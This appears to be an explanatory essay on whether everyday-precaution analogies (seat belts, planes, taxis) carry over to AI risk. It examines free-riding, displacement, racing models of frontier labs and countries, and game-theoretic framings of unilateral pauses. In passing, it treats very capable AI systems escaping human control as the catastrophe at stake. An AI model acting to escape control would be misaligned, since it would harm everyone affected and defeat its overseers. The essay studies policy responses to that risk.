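# Personal precaution and collective action in the case for AI safety

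## What do comparisons with everyday precautions assume?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of the field deals with the possibility that very capable AI systems will escape human control, or help someone make a biological weapon, and that a large share of humanity will die as a result. No such catastrophe has happened, so people who want companies and governments to take the possibility seriously often compare it to dangers that everyone already takes precautions against. Drivers wear seat belts, households fit smoke alarms, and nobody would knowingly board an aircraft that its own engineers distrusted. They argue that if a modest chance of death justifies care in those cases, a similar chance of everyone dying should justify care with AI.

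These are all personal precautions, meaning acts that lower a person's own risk whatever others do. Several companies, in more than one country, are frontier developers, meaning they build the most capable AI models of their time. If one of them stops, it is still exposed to whatever the others build. How much this weakens the comparison depends on its assumptions, which are easiest to find in the versions advocates use.

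### Planes, taxis and seat belts

The best-known comparison is probably with boarding a plane. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, asked readers of the *New York Times* to imagine that half the engineers who built a plane see a 10 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone. "Would you still board?" they asked. The figures match a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers, half of whom put the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad and as permanent, at 10 percent or more. In *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, Raskin put the same question to a television interviewer, who replied, "Leave me at the gate!" Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, instead described five Dreamliners crashing every day and answered for the reader: "You wouldn't fly. Nobody would."

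Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine being in a taxi with two close relatives. A drawbridge is opening ahead, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. In the scenario, the reader declines because "this is real life and you are not insane". Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5.

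The seat belt comparison is used when the probabilities are much smaller. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend giving great weight to the far future. Critics worry that this view leads people to chase tiny probabilities. According to *Strong longtermism is subject to worries about fanaticism*, Greaves and MacAskill answer that driving 500 miles, or cycling 35, carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, yet it "doesn't seem at all fanatical" to wear a seat belt or a helmet.

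### The argument as an inequality

These comparisons have the same form. A person faces a loss L with probability p. A precaution costs c and lowers the probability to p′. The precaution pays when

(p − p′) × L > c

that is, when the reduction in risk, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the price. In Häggström's taxi p is 0.01, refusing brings it to zero, and the price is five minutes. Five minutes divided by 0.01 is 500 minutes, so refusing pays if the people in the car value their lives at more than a little over eight hours. For the seat belt, suppose that the belt halves a one-in-a-million risk and that the driver puts a value of $10 million on staying alive. The belt is then worth $5 on a 500-mile trip, against the few seconds it takes to fasten.

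A large p does not by itself show that the inequality holds, because the inequality depends on the difference between p and p′. A disaster can be very likely while one person's chance of averting it is close to zero. Thornley (2026) made this point about AI safety work in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. (A Pascal's mugging is a demand that someone pay for a tiny chance of an enormous result.) *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* describes a stranger who asks for a wallet in return for saving everyone from hell and insists that the offer is sound because the probability of hell is 50 percent. Nobody should pay, because the decision depends on the chance that handing over the wallet prevents hell, and the 50 percent is only the chance that hell comes about.

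With a plane or a taxi this distinction makes no practical difference. Declining takes the passenger's risk from that trip to zero, so p − p′ is simply p, and a frightening p is all the argument needs. That convenience comes from three assumptions, which nobody bothers to state about a seat belt because they so obviously hold for one:

- The person's own choice sets their exposure. A driver who buckles up is safer at once, and nobody else has to agree.
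- Other people's choices do not restore the risk. Motorists don't aim for a car because its driver is wearing a belt.
- Whoever pays gets the benefit. The driver puts up with the strap, and the driver survives.

A seat belt protects a driver even when someone else's recklessness causes the crash, but a developer that shuts down its own project is still exposed to the danger from a rival's.

### A developer, a country and a citizen

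By stopping, a developer removes whatever danger its own models would have added, which may be worthwhile. But total risk, the probability of an AI catastrophe from any source, also depends on what its rivals do, so the developer controls only part of the risk it faces. Rivals may also respond by hiring the staff who leave, winning the customers and taking over the lead. This is called displacement, and it restores some of the risk that stopping removed. The developer alone bears the lost revenue, while everyone, including its competitors, shares any gain in safety.

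A country can do more, since it can halt every developer on its territory at once, but it is still exposed to AI built elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for global enforcement because anyone building superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people), anywhere on earth, "would threaten everyone". Developers abroad can take up the work that the country gave up, and the country bears the losses from halting development while foreigners share the reduction in risk.

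The plane comparison addresses citizens who build no AI, and they are the worst placed of all to protect themselves. A newspaper reader can avoid the risk of flying by staying off planes, but refusing to use a chatbot does not reduce the danger from a runaway AI system. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, an essay on AI that designs its own successors, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) notes that "we can't just get off the planet", and recalls that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, once pointed out to Elon Musk that AI could simply follow people who left. Citizens therefore have no private precaution for other people's choices to undo. They can still campaign or vote for rules that bind developers, but they would spend their own time and money on a benefit shared by the whole population.

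### Some vocabulary

Economics and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, have names for these difficulties.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of one's choice that falls on others, as when smoke from a wood stove drifts into the neighbours' bedroom. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build human-level AI, contrasts AI catastrophe with the conventional externality, where a third party bears the whole cost. In the model, the catastrophe harms every player alike, including the one who caused it. A reckless developer therefore has some selfish reason to be careful, but that reason extends only to its own share of the loss.

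A *best response* is a person's best choice given what everyone else is doing. When snow covers the road, someone may want to walk to work if the neighbours are driving, but drive if the neighbours are walking and the road is clear of cars. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium in France, as is everyone driving on the left in Britain.

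A *coordination failure* is an outcome that is worse for everyone than some alternative but persists because no party gains by changing course alone. When a whole concert audience stands up, people's legs hurt and they see no better than when they were all sitting, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes AI companies in much the same position, where each wishes, "or claim[s] to wish," to slow down but cannot because the others would overtake it. The qualification matters because it is hard to tell from outside whether a company is stuck or would have gone just as fast anyway.

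*Racing* means developing faster or less carefully than one otherwise would, for fear that a rival will get there first. Two newspapers race when each prints a story before checking it properly because the other might print it first. *Free-riding* means enjoying safety, or any other shared good, that others provide without contributing one's own share, like a flatmate who uses the kitchen but never cleans it. The two often occur together, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, distinguishes them. Competitive pressure in a race directly erodes safety, while free-riding can defeat a safety measure even when all parties agree that it would help them.

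### Juvshik's free-rider argument

In 2023, the philosopher Tim Juvshik applied this to AI in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*. Thousands of researchers and technology leaders had just signed an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Juvshik complained that no mechanism existed to enforce such a pause.

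The argument begins with a city that wants a subway. Every inhabitant would gain from having one, but each would gain a little more by letting the others pay, since the trains will run anyway if most people contribute. If everyone reasons this way, the subway is never built. Juvshik holds that AI research has the same structure. Its dangers reach everybody, including people who never use it, so everyone has an interest in careful development. But if some companies pause, those that carry on have a financial interest in getting ahead, and they also share the benefits of the safer development that the pause brings about.

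Countries can behave in the same way. If the United States regulated AI research, China and Japan could continue their own programmes. Similarly, some countries can keep emitting greenhouse gases while others cut back under the Paris climate agreement, which the United Nations cannot enforce. Juvshik concludes that goodwill will not be enough and that rules need penalties. The suggestions range from fines and oversight boards to shutting down laboratories and, in extreme cases, criminal charges.

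The conclusion seems right, but the subway comparison is loose in two places. Juvshik calls AI itself the public good, yet a company can refuse its model to anyone who doesn't pay. Nobody can be excluded from the safety, and that is the part that resembles a subway. A subway also survives a few fare dodgers. If a single careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, then a company that continues after the others pause may destroy the safety it was benefiting from, which is closer to racing than to free-riding. The free-rider label suits the industry's shared reputation better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole AI business, with competitors bearing much of the loss, and predicts that each firm will take too little care as a result.

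People inside the companies have since said much the same. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier developers, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Employees have an interest in presenting their employers' speed as forced, so these statements are better evidence of how the situation looks from inside than of what would happen if one company stopped.

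### Two uses of the comparison

None of this weakens the comparison as a reason to take the risk seriously. Someone who wears a seat belt against a one-in-a-million danger can't consistently dismiss a much larger one because it will probably not happen. That argument depends only on p and L, and it holds regardless of who is in a position to act. Societies also take precautions that protect people other than the person taking them. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of aircraft and building inspectors. Each inspection lowers the chance of disaster very slightly, yet people praise thorough inspectors rather than mock them.

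Most of the advocates quoted above use the comparison in this way. Right after comparing AI to a plane, Harari and colleagues write that technology companies are "caught in a race to put all of humanity on that plane", and they address their appeal to world leaders. Noetel wants mandatory safety testing and independent audits. In *Introducing LawZero*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compares AI development to driving one's family up an unfamiliar mountain road in fog, and in the same passage he blames competition between companies and countries for the speed. Juvshik's argument does not count against any of them, since they too ask for more than one company's restraint.

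The comparison works less well as advice to one developer, and Häggström's taxi is the clearest case. The passenger escapes the danger by refusing the ride, but if Altman decided against releasing GPT-5, the danger from every other company's models would remain. Häggström knows this, and lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely reasons why the companies carry on. The reply is that explaining a behaviour does not excuse it. That may well be correct, but it gives Altman a moral reason not to release the model, whereas the passenger refused in order to stay alive.

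The objection depends on rivals wanting to continue, and Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks people assume this too quickly. People around the world eat hardly any sand, without a treaty against it, because almost nobody stands to gain from eating it. If the best available understanding were that a certain kind of AI would ruin whoever built it, each developer could avoid building it out of self-interest, and no rival would restore the risk by building it instead. Grace allows that developers may be wrong about the danger, or may accept it for a chance at scientific success. Still, persuading developers to take the risk seriously could change how much they value their rivals' restraint.

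Short of that, a developer applying the seat-belt reasoning to itself has to estimate p′, the total risk that remains after it stops and its rivals respond. If p′ is almost the same as p, stopping adds very little safety. If stopping lowers total risk by even one percentage point, whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on whose loss is included in L. Reducing the risk to the company's own future by one point may not justify what the company gives up by stopping, but if L includes all eight billion people, the same reduction saves 80 million lives in expectation.

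## How much does total risk fall when one developer or country stops?

Suppose three developers are building advanced AI, and each project has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Everyone survives only if all three projects go well. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so total risk is 27.1 percent. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, total risk falls to 19 percent. By contrast, someone who declines a flight with a 10 percent chance of crashing cuts their risk from that flight to zero.

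The developer cut total risk by 8.1 percentage points, slightly less than the 10 percent risk of its own project, because sometimes a rival would have caused the catastrophe anyway. Stopping reduces total risk less when the rivals are more dangerous. If each of the other two projects had a 50 percent chance of going wrong, total risk would start at 77.5 percent and fall only to 75 percent.

If all three developers use the same training method, and it has a 10 percent chance of failing for all of them at once, total risk is 10 percent whether or not one of them stops. If each developer instead had an independent 10 percent chance of failure, one stopping would cut total risk by 8.1 percentage points. Developers borrow a lot from each other, so the true reduction is probably between zero and 8.1 points.

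The calculation also assumes that rivals don't react. If the two remaining developers take over the lead and staff of the one that stopped, and this raises each project's risk from 10 percent to 14.6 percent, total risk returns to 27.1 percent.

### When stopping makes things worse

In the calculations above, displacement can at worst cancel the gain from stopping, unless rivals become much more dangerous. It can do more harm if the first developer to build very powerful AI determines the outcome for everyone, either by losing control of it or by succeeding and then protecting the world from later projects.

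Suppose a careful developer's AI would have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's AI would have a 20 percent chance. If they are equally likely to arrive first, total risk is the average, 12.5 percent. If the careful developer stops, the careless one will arrive first, and total risk rises to 20 percent. Stopping reduces total risk only if the resulting delay brings the careless developer's risk below 12.5 percent, perhaps because that developer no longer feels hurried or because safety researchers have more time.

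That is a large reduction to expect from a delay, but the reduction needed depends on the careful developer's chance of arriving first, which was 50 percent in this example. If that chance is q, stopping lowers total risk only if it cuts the rival's risk by more than q × 15 points. A developer with a 90 percent chance of arriving first should stop only if that takes more than 13.5 points off the rival's risk. For one with a 10 percent chance, anything over 1.5 points is enough, so a company that is far behind can't easily use this argument to justify carrying on. If the careless developer stops instead, total risk falls from 12.5 percent to 5 percent, but most developers presumably think of themselves as the careful one.

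The result also assumes that the danger ends once the first developer succeeds. If the careless developer carries on and its AI remains just as dangerous, the two risks combine to 24 percent. The careful developer then lowers the total to 20 percent by stopping, so its decision is mildly helpful instead of harmful.

### How rivals respond

Anthropic has applied the displacement argument to itself. According to the 2026 forum post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, the company argued that frontier development needs a pause but that it could not pause alone because of less cautious developers. The post calls this "a lot like lip service" but also plausible, because the future would look worse with a less careful company in the lead.

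A developer that stops may also lose influence. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed" but concedes that commercial success brings influence over policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 also expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. A lead that short weakens the case for stopping, which would delay the frontier by a few weeks at most, and also the case for continuing, since Anthropic could hardly count on being first.

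How much rivals gain when a developer stops depends partly on how it stops. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), proposes that a company halt its frontier training and move the staff to product work and to alignment (trying to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend). The company would resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause. Because it would keep its researchers and customers during the pause, rivals would gain less.

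Stopping can also slow rivals down, because many of them learn from the leader. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues that limits on American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers would have weaker American models and algorithms to steal, and weaker models to distil, which means training their own models on the outputs of better ones. The group adds that China might adopt limits too, for its own safety. The extra time could go into safety research and into security, which is currently too poor to keep out a determined state. Racing gains a company little if its best model leaks as soon as it exists, so pausing to improve security might even leave the United States further ahead later on.

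Commenters under the 2025 essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* disagreed about whether these effects outweigh displacement. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that an American slowdown without a firm agreement would narrow the gap between countries, leaving the leader less time to spend on safety when it matters most. A commenter called Larks suggested three ways this could be wrong. The other country might gain so large a lead that it had room to be careful, it might relax and pause too, or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman thought the first two unlikely. He saw some truth in the third, but thought the gap would still close on balance and the rival would slow down mostly in the early stages, when slowing matters less.

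### Three competing labs

The economist Li Gan (2026) models such a race numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three identical labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety, and the period lasts 18 months. The labs need about 15 months to get halfway and only three for the rest, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

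The danger at any moment is a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. It has two parts, which Gan explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accrues for every month that the model is there. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both parts:

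hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

In the model, a year of safety research at the 5 percent level cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

In Gan's model, slowing down reduces risk only because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. The delay itself spreads the same advances over more months, so step hazard (the risk from each advance) stays the same and state hazard (the risk that builds up over time) grows. If safety research produced nothing, neither the racing labs nor a regulator would want to slow down. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and this is probably the least certain number in the model.

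The labs also compete for commercial leadership, which is worth half of the industry's total value. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with one in three when all three are level. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of all of them.

To work out how fast each lab will go, Gan asks how much safety one more month of delay would have to buy before the lab accepted it. The unit is cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added together. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which corresponds to an 11 percent chance of catastrophe, and the racing labs' 75 percent corresponds to about 1.39. At racing speed, one month of delay by the whole industry takes 0.083 off that total, or 8.3 percent in Gan's units. That lowers the probability of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points. Further months generally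 buy less, so labs slow down until the next month's benefit drops to the smallest amount they will accept. Gan calls that amount a hurdle, and it depends on who decides:

- Under a common rule, which moves all three labs together to maximize their joint value, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month. Nobody gains or loses ground, so the only cost of waiting is that profits arrive a month later.
- If each lab decides for itself but the prize goes to a random lab, the hurdle is 0.75 percent. A lab that waits alone removes only its own third of the industry's hazard, yet it still waits the full month for its profits, so it wants three times as much in return.
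- If earlier arrival also improves the odds of winning the prize, the hurdle is 8.3 percent. Most of the price of waiting is now the chance of losing the prize to a rival.

In symbols, with N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a prize worth a share π of the industry's value, and a number κ for how strongly a head start affects the odds, the racing hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

With three labs this comes to 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent. The outcomes differ enormously:

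| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab almost stops, two respond | 0.06% for one lab, 35% for the others | differs by lab | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs decide alone, random prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

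When one lab almost stops, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is a large reduction, but only about 27 percent of what the same restriction achieves when it binds all three labs. The proportion is similar for partial restraint. If one lab cuts its research to 10 percent of its computing power, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three make the same cut.

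The 6 percent figure depends on a rule that stretches an 18-month period to almost six years. If the rule can add at most a year, the lowest figure it can reach is 47 percent, which is not so far below what one lab achieves by nearly giving up. A common rule is powerful in this model mainly because it lets the labs wait for a very long time.

Most of the fall from 75 to 57 percent comes directly from the one lab stopping. If its rivals had kept going at full speed, the risk would still have dropped to about 61 percent, since the industry's hazard is the average of the three labs' hazards. The last 4 points come from the rivals' decision to slow down, which is less certain. With one competitor nearly out of the contest, each remaining lab is more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But smaller differences in speed can decide a contest between two level labs, which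 gives them a reason to hurry. Gan finds that when one of three level labs holds back slightly, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In the main example the ratio is exactly three, so the others don't respond to slight restraint and slow down only if the lab holds back a lot.

The model leaves out displacement in the ordinary sense, since each lab's computing power grows at the same rate whatever happens. It also leaves out the copying of ideas between labs, so it omits considerations on both sides. And because the labs are identical, it can't represent the earlier case in which the careful developer stops and the careless one continues.

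### How far to trust the figures

Gan presents the inputs as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. To see how much depends on the 75 percent, Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25 percent. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 points to 21. The racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, still almost seven times the common rule's. If one lab stopped in this case and its rivals kept their pace, the same averaging would give a risk of about 18 or 19 percent. The reduction would be close to a third of what the common rule achieves, compared with about a fifth in the 75 percent case under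 the same assumption about rivals. Stopping alone does relatively better when the remaining danger is small, as in the opening arithmetic.

The role of the prize is less certain than the hurdles suggest. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that behaviour, so the 7.5 percent follows from the assumed speed. The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule also depends on what Gan changes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, but removing it after making each lab count the full hazard from its own research closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent, or 44 percent in the 25 percent case.

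Matthew Barnett, another commenter in the 2025 discussion, would explain the same speed without a prize for winning. He points out that founders, employees and investors would all lose everything in an extinction, and that the main benefits of AI are widely shared, so each lab already weighs much of what society would weigh. On this view, labs go fast because they disagree with their critics about how dangerous AI is. Gan's own checks are consistent with this explanation. At a full-speed risk of 10 percent, a month of delay at racing speed is worth 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent hurdle that applies without any contest. Labs would therefore spend more than half their computing power on capability research even if speed did not improve their chances of winning. According to Gan, median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although those answers do not assume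 a takeoff at full speed. A lab that believes such figures might go just as fast without rivals, in which case their restraint would do little to slow it down.

In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder. With the contest otherwise unchanged, two labs would each use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research, while four or five would each use 95 percent, which is everything except the fixed safety share. If labs are required to do more safety research, they respond by going faster, which offsets some of the benefit. Raising every lab's safety share to 25 percent lowers racing risk from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same share under a common rule. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pledge that sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

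The last, more surprising result is that all labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability findings immediately, because each lab's research would advance every lab at once and none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### One country stopping

A country that imposes a common rule at home still has rivals abroad. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan adds to the model a foreign follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining capability gap each month.

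If the leader halts, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. At the start, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. As it gets closer, there is less left to copy, and it has to rely on its own research, which is much slower. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own work would catch up in six months. So the more a rival depends on the leader, the longer the leader can stop before the rival catches up, which supports Larks's point about copying. Shulman's point also holds, since the gap does close.

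The 12 months, however, is an assumption Gan took from the AI Futures Project, which estimated that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Gan then calculated how much copying those estimates imply. In a simpler version, diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. Nobody has measured the share directly.

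If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its capability research into safety, the chance falls to 29 percent. If it instead gives all its computing power to customers during the pause and does no dedicated safety research, the chance falls only to 71 percent, and the follower overtakes it. Most of the benefit of stopping therefore depends on the leader using the pause for safety research.

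Even the 29 percent depends on the danger ending everywhere once the first country completes the takeoff period, for example because its AI can defend against the other's. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes its own takeoff, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The follower's own caution then matters far more. The risk after the pause would be 62 percent if the follower learned as much from safety research as the leader does at full speed, and 47 percent if it adopted half of the leader's safety progress on top of its usual learning. A country that pauses alone therefore has good reason to share its safety findings freely.

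Some domestic limits raise global risk. Gan tested a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a rule that labs may use only older models to do AI research. If the leader had no competitors, these would lower the risk from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent respectively. With a follower competing, they raise global risk from 80 percent to 97 and 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end of the takeoff period, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up with dangerous models of its own. Fixing the shares of computing power at 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers global risk to 41 percent.

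This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's advice to slow down late, because the danger is highest then and more capable AI can help with safety work. Both positions seem reasonable on their own assumptions. The group would relax its limits if China sped up, while Gan's ceiling stays fixed whatever the follower does. A government that adjusts to what its rival does would probably avoid the worst of these results.

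A leader that stops for too long can also lose its lead. The near-total slowdown that worked well as a common rule for three labs would let a foreign follower overtake after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until the end, the leader has to keep at least 0.85 percent of its computing power on capability research. At its usual level of safety research, that leaves global risk at 72 percent, most of it from the follower. If better security halved the rate at which the leader's ideas spread, it could pause for about 15 months and bring the risk down to 18 percent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as export controls on chips might, would allow a pause of about 13 months and bring the risk down to 24 percent. Two countries that paused together would not face overtaking in the same way, although growing computing power would also limit how long their pause could last.

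### Weakest links, sums and best efforts

Economists have long distinguished several ways that individual efforts combine into a shared result. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) noted that theorists usually add the contributions together, as with the buckets of water that villagers carry to a fire. For some goods, though, only the smallest contribution counts, so a sea wall built in sections protects only as well as its lowest section. For others, only the largest counts. If one astronomer spots an approaching asteroid, it doesn't matter how many others missed it.

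Hirshleifer showed that free-riding is a much milder problem in the weakest-link case than where contributions add up, because anyone who neglects their section of the wall floods their own house. It is worst in the best-effort case, because an astronomer who stays in bed can still hope that another is awake. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the predicted pattern in laboratory experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989).

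The careful and careless developers from earlier, with risks of 5 and 20 percent, show how much depends on the type of danger:

| How the risks combine | Both continue | Careful developer stops | Careless developer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each project adds its own risk | 24% | 20% | 5% |
| The least careful project decides | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| The most careful project decides | 5% | 20% | 5% |

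AI catastrophe seems closest to the first two rows as long as nobody can contain another developer's runaway system. A careful company cannot make up for a careless one, and by stopping, it removes at most its own risk. Stopping doesn't reduce total risk at all if the remaining danger comes from a flaw that the least careful developer is sure to run into first.

The best-effort row would apply if the most careful developer's AI could protect everyone from the other AIs. In that case, that developer should never stop. The equal race, with its 12.5 percent risk, lies between the second and third rows because the careful developer protects everyone only when it arrives first. We don't know whether such protection is possible, but Gan's figures of 29 and 94 percent show that the answer greatly affects the risk. Safety research is more plausibly a best-effort good already, because one lab's discovery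 can protect every model whose developer adopts it.

Even if AI does resemble a sea wall, Hirshleifer's result may be less encouraging for AI, because a developer could gain more from neglecting safety than a villager could from neglecting the wall. Either would suffer the resulting disaster along with everyone else, but the villager saves only a few days' work, while the developer might finish first and win the industry's largest prize. In Gan's main example, that prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 percent that a lab demands for a month's delay.

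## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who doubt that developers could ever agree to slow down often call the AI race a *prisoner's dilemma*. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each will get a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet. If AI development works like this, each developer does best by racing whether or not its rival stops, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Reassurance would then be useless, because a developer that knew its rival had stopped would race anyway. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a heavy penalty for racing, could help.

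In a *stag hunt*, each player needs only reassurance that the other will cooperate. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases rabbits goes hungry. Each therefore wants to do whatever the other does, so both hunting the stag and both chasing rabbits are equilibria.

In *chicken*, each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves is humiliated. A driver who expects the other to swerve should keep going, but one who expects the other to keep going should swerve, because a crash is worse than humiliation.

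### How the danger decides the game

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or stop. Each developer values a safe win at 100, a safe win by its rival at 60, both stopping at 70 and a catastrophe at 0. If both race, they are equally likely to win. Let q1 be the risk of catastrophe if only one races, and q2 the risk if both race. q2 is presumably higher, since rivals in a hurry take less care, as in the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled in 2016.

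A developer that races alone can expect 100 × (1 − q1), and one that stops while its rival races can expect 60 × (1 − q1). If both race, each can expect 80 × (1 − q2), since 80 is the average of the payoffs for winning and losing.

| q1 | q2 | Race alone | Both stop | Both race | Stop while the rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 80 | 70 | 56 | 48 | Prisoner's dilemma |
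| 20% | 50% | 80 | 70 | 40 | 48 | Chicken |
| 40% | 50% | 60 | 70 | 40 | 36 | Stag hunt |
| 40% | 60% | 60 | 70 | 32 | 36 | Stopping is always best |

When q1 is 20 percent and q2 is 30 percent, a developer gains 10 points by racing if its rival stops and 8 points if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 56 points each, although they would have gotten 70 each if both had stopped. If q2 rises to 50 percent, a developer still gains by racing if its rival stops, but it should stop if it is sure its rival will race. If q1 is 40 percent and q2 is 50 percent, a developer no longer gains by racing alone, so it has a reason to race only if its rival might.

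If the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent when one developer races and 60 percent when both do, stopping is best whatever the rival does. Personal prudence again leads to the right choice, because a developer can decide to stop without knowing anything about its rival, just as a driver can decide to wear a seat belt. But if the rival keeps racing, stopping only lowers the risk from 60 percent to 40, which leaves the developer far less safe than someone who stays off a plane.

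Which game the developers are playing depends on two comparisons. A developer whose rival has stopped should race only if q1 is below 30 percent, because above that the chance of a safe win is worth less than 70. A developer whose rival is racing should race too, unless doing so lowers the chance of survival by more than a quarter. The payoffs are the same in all four rows, so two people who agree on what winning and losing are worth can still disagree about which game it is.

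If the risks are low enough, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. With risks of 5 and 10 percent, each developer gets 72 if both race, slightly more than if both stop. Game theorists call this a *deadlock*.

### How high does the danger have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a similar model to answer two people who consider an agreement hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a treaty would be unstable because breaking it to build superintelligence first would be so easy and so rewarding. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because countries can build bombs without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back could not retaliate, so Ash thinks an agreement makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above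 50 percent.

In the essay's model, nothing happens if nobody builds. Winning is worth W, losing costs the same amount, and a catastrophe costs D. The probability of catastrophe, q, is the same whoever builds and however many race. A country whose rival has stopped will gain by racing if (1 − q) × W is greater than q × D, so the race is a stag hunt when

q > W / (W + D)

Ash's 50 percent threshold is correct if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

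The formula does not include the cost of losing, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. Fear of a Chinese or American victory, however great, therefore cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It does make cooperation in the stag hunt harder, because a country that stops while its rival keeps racing will suffer more.

The formula depends heavily on the ratio of D to W, which people disagree about. One commenter noted that for an individual leader, fast progress towards superintelligence could determine whether they die of old age or live more or less forever. Someone who thinks this way might value winning nearly as much as they fear extinction, which would bring the threshold back towards Ash's 50 percent.

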